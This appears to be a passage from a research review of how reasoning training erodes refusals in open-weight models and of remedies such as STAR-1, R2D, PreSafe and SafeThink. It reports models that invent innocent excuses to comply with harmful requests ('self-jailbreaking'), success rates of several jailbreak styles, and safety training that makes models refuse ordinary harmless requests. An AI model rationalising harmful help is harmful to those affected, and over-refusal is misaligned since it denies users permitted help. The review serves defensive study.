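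Open weights let researchers test more directly how reasoning training affects safety. They take a model that already refuses harmful requests, train it on harmless reasoning problems, and give it the same harmful requests before and after. They can then add safety training and measure how much safety it restores and how much performance the model loses.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

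In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach of Brown University compared models before and after reasoning training. They tested nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. Three were s1.1 models, which another team had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 chat models on 1,000 worked problems. On 313 plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time after it.

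GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. A single useful detail is enough for a 2, so the rates include some answers that would barely help a criminal.

The s1.1 models give the cleanest comparison because, unlike DeepSeek's smaller distilled models, they started from chat models that already refused.

The reasoning models often invented innocent explanations for harmful requests. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. In other traces, models treated the request as fiction, education or a hypothetical exercise. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the user supplied no such excuse. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful responses. The researchers found none of the phrases typical of self-jailbreaking,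 such as "maybe the user", in the training data for s1.1.

When asked to label the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. Yong and Bach take this as evidence against ordinary forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases a model's refusals. However, a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests could still label them correctly. As with the distilled R1 models, the experiment also had no control fine-tuned without the reasoning traces, so the fine-tuning itself could have caused the drop in refusals.

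It is also unclear how much the excuses cause the compliance. In s1.1-7B, a self-jailbreaking sentence strengthened an internal signal linked to compliance and weakened one linked to perceived harm, while replacement sentences without an excuse barely changed either signal. But s1.1-7B already leaned towards complying at the last token of the prompt, whereas the original Qwen model leaned strongly against it. Some of the excuses may therefore result from a decision to comply that was already likely.

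A small amount of safety data restored most of the refusals. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the Qwen model on the 1,000 worked problems plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety rules. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Requests | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (StrongREJECT) | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| The same, in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| The same, with the start of the answer supplied | 92.1% | 14.6% |
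| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The model did as well on mathematics and science as before. In about 37% of its safe responses, the trace still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. More examples of the same kind might not help much against jailbreaks. In a Llama model, the rate on WildJailbreak was 24.6% with 50 examples and 21.4% with the full set of 1,000. The examples contained only plain requests, and Yong and Bach suggest adding jailbreaks. They did not report whether the retrained models refused more harmless requests.

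### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Safety Tax* by adding safety training to s1.1-32B after its reasoning training. They compared two training sets, each with 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One was a sample of the SafeChain data, which has long reasoning traces, and the other was DirectRefusal, which has the same short trace before every refusal. A classifier judged the answers to 1,000 harmful test questions.

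| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |

The first two rows support the findings of Yong and Bach with different questions and a different judge. Both teams tested models from before and after the same training, so they can attribute the loss of safety to that training. A comparison between R1 and o1 would not allow this. The size of the loss depends on the training data. LIMO-32B, trained from the same Qwen model on different reasoning examples, gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time, about half as often as s1.1-32B. The test also counts some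 fairly mild answers as harmful, including one that named a Spanish swear word.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance caused by safety training, or zero if there is no drop:

tax = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ))

Here *J* is reasoning performance, and θ₀ and θ are the model's weights before and after safety training. For s1.1-32B, the tax was 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than it had been before its reasoning training.

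Jiang and colleagues, who made SafeChain, found that it preserved reasoning performance in distilled R1 models. SafeChain's traces came from R1-70b, so the data resembled what those models already wrote. Huang and colleagues got a similar result with the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, whose accuracy on GPQA fell by only 1.0 point after training on SafeChain. They suggest that data resembling a model's own writing harms its reasoning less. However, SafeChain also did less for that model's safety, lowering its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B had the worst result, losing 8 points on GPQA without becoming any safer.

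Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. That is probably too strong, given how much the tax varied between models and datasets. Yong and Bach avoided a measurable tax by mixing safety and reasoning examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a safety-training method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and cites a finding that shorter traces in the safety data can improve the balance. If that finding holds, DirectRefusal's tax may have come more from the repetitiveness of its traces than from their length.

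### Teaching models to reason about safety

One remedy is to train the model to consider safety rules in its trace, as deliberative alignment does. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a small public dataset for this, *STAR-1*, which is the source of Yong and Bach's 50 examples. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests, sorted them into eight categories and wrote a policy for each category. R1 then answered each request, given the relevant policy. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning, and they kept only those with full marks on all three. From the remaining 2,368 examples they chose a varied set of 1,000.

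Fine-tuning on these examples raised the average safety scores of five distilled R1 models from between 36% and 68% to between 90% and 96%. Their accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points on average, though the largest model gained 1.3 points and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.0. This average drop is much smaller than the one Huang and colleagues measured on s1.1-32B. The team used a learning rate only a fifth as high, so each update changed the weights less, and the fine-tuning data came from R1, as the distilled models' own training data had.

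Wang and colleagues also trained models on the same requests and answers with the reasoning traces removed, a control that OpenAI's ablation of deliberative alignment lacked. The table gives average safety scores on four sets of harmful requests.

| Starting model | Before | Trained with traces | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
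| Distilled R1, 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen chat model, 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen chat model, 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama chat model, 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Training on the traces helped the reasoning models, especially the smallest, but the chat models did slightly better when trained on answers alone, which gave them the highest scores in the table. So safety data seems to work best when it matches the way a model already responds, and the results don't show that reasoning about safety is better in general.

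In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models to label their own reasoning. Their method, R2D, trains an ordinary chat model to imitate reasoning traces from R1-70b and to tag each step, after writing it, as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. The service hides steps tagged unsafe from the user.

Part of the training compares the probability *a* that the model gives to the correct tag with the probability *b* that it gives to the opposite tag. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

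−log σ(log *a* − log *b*) = −log(*a* / (*a* + *b*))

If the model gives the correct tag a probability of 0.6 and the opposite tag 0.3, the loss is −log(0.667), or 0.41. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.05. The model therefore learns to tell safe steps from unsafe ones, in addition to imitating the traces.

Zhu and colleagues tested six chat models on 100 harmful requests, using jailbreaks developed in advance. One automated method, PAIR, succeeded 38% to 66% of the time before R2D training and 0% to 11% afterwards. None of the models had a reasoning stage before the training, so these results don't show how well R2D would protect a model like R1.

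### Deciding before the trace begins

The opposite remedy is to make the model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, based their method, PreSafe, on a test of distilled R1 models with reasoning switched on and off. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 70.9% of StrongREJECT requests with reasoning on and 3.1% with it off. Switching reasoning off permanently would be a poor fix, because without it the model's AIME score fell from 50.0% to 19.3% and the model still complied with about a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts.

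PreSafe trains the reasoning model to make the same decision as a safer model about whether to refuse a request. The researchers first give a set of requests to two safer models, DeepSeek-V3 and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model with reasoning off, and record which ones each model refuses. They then use these records to train a classifier built on BERT, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The classifier estimates the probability *p*′ that the safer model would refuse a new request. This is much quicker than generating an answer, so the researchers can label far more requests.

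Next, the researchers attach an auxiliary head to the reasoning model. It averages the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the prompt and turns the result into its own refusal probability *p*, using the same formula as a linear probe. But a probe leaves the network unchanged, whereas PreSafe changes the network so that the head's prediction improves. The alignment loss for one request is

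*L*(align) = −[*p*′ log *p* + (1 − *p*′) log(1 − *p*)]

If the classifier gives a disguised request a 0.95 probability of refusal and the head gives it 0.30, the loss is 1.16. If training raises the head's estimate to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.22. To raise that estimate, the network has to represent the prompt so that the right decision is easier to read before the trace begins.

The combined loss adds this to ordinary fine-tuning:

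*L* = *L*(task) + λ*L*(align)

The task loss trains the model to answer harmless requests with a full reasoning trace and to refuse harmful ones immediately. The researchers set λ to 0.5. They remove the classifier and the head after training, so the model runs at its normal speed.

The table compares PreSafe with SafeChain and R2D on the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. A different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored these responses, so the starting rate on StrongREJECT is 66.0% instead of 70.9%.

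| Added training | StrongREJECT, attack success | WildJailbreak, attack success | Ordinary harmless requests refused | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| SafeChain | 45.2% | 48.0% | 9.6% | 46.7% |
| R2D | 16.3% | 65.0% | 38.2% | 30.7% |
| PreSafe | 5.4% | 18.8% | 11.4% | 46.0% |

Chen and colleagues also trained a version without the auxiliary head. Its attack success rate was 11.2% on StrongREJECT and 53.6% on WildJailbreak. Most of the gain on plain requests therefore came from fine-tuning the model to refuse immediately, while the head made the larger difference against jailbreaks.

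All these attacks were static. The study used StrongREJECT's requests in plain form, WildJailbreak is a fixed collection, and the other jailbreaks were developed against different models. PreSafe has not yet been tested against attackers who can adapt to it, and they might do better. It also has not been tested on requests whose harm becomes clear only after several steps of reasoning, like the scattered fragments that gpt-oss-120b recognised more often at higher effort, and it could struggle with these.

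PreSafe's lead over R2D doesn't show which remedy is better, because R2D was designed for chat models and may be a weak example of teaching a model to reason about safety. Wang and colleagues tested STAR-1 on the same distilled model, with prompt sets of the same size from the same two collections. With STAR-1, 1.0% of responses were unsafe on StrongREJECT and 12.4% on WildJailbreak, both lower than PreSafe's rates. The two teams used different judges and sampling settings, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that reasoning about safety necessarily works less well than deciding in advance.

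### Steering the first few steps

A reasoning model's safety may be recoverable without retraining. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, which uses a second model to score each reasoning step for safety. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model try again.

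The tests covered six open models that reason about images and text. With the intervention, the success rate of one set of image-based jailbreaks against R1-Onevision fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL, the base model without reasoning training, was 19.1%. R1-Onevision's accuracy on a visual mathematics test barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%. Intervening only in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough.

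Prompting the model to reconsider worked only when the prompt mentioned safety. "Wait, think again" did not bring the reasoning above the safety threshold. Sampling up to 20 alternative next steps without the safety phrase also failed, while two samples could be enough with it. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that a trace rarely changes direction by itself after its opening, but it also shows that an outside intervention can redirect it.

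Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks they tested on, which may have slightly inflated the results. SafeThink also requires running a second model alongside the first and controlling the trace. A developer can do both, but a user who downloads the model can skip them.

### The cost in harmless requests

Ri and colleagues found that existing safety methods for reasoning models largely push them towards refusing harmless requests as well. For example, with R2D, the six reasoning models in the PreSafe study refused between 37% and 72% of ordinary harmless requests.

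Wang and colleagues also found over-refusal. On XSTest, two models trained on STAR-1 avoided it only 68.9% of the time. Also training them on up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised this rate to 78.1%, but lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

PreSafe's 11.4% is lower than R2D's rate but could still be too high for a service that receives few harmful requests. Suppose only one request in 1,000 is harmful. By the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model, PreSafe raises the chance of refusing that request from 34% to 95%, but also leads the model to refuse about 74 more harmless ones. Chen and colleagues summarise this balance with an F1 score, on which PreSafe does very well, but they calculated it from 313 harmful and 500 harmless requests, a higher share of harmful requests than most services would see.

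The trade-off can be avoided. PreSafe raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 74.0% to 97.1% and lowered it on harmless ones from 16.8% to 10.4%. However, the harmless requests were everyday instructions, and harmless requests that look suspicious, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.
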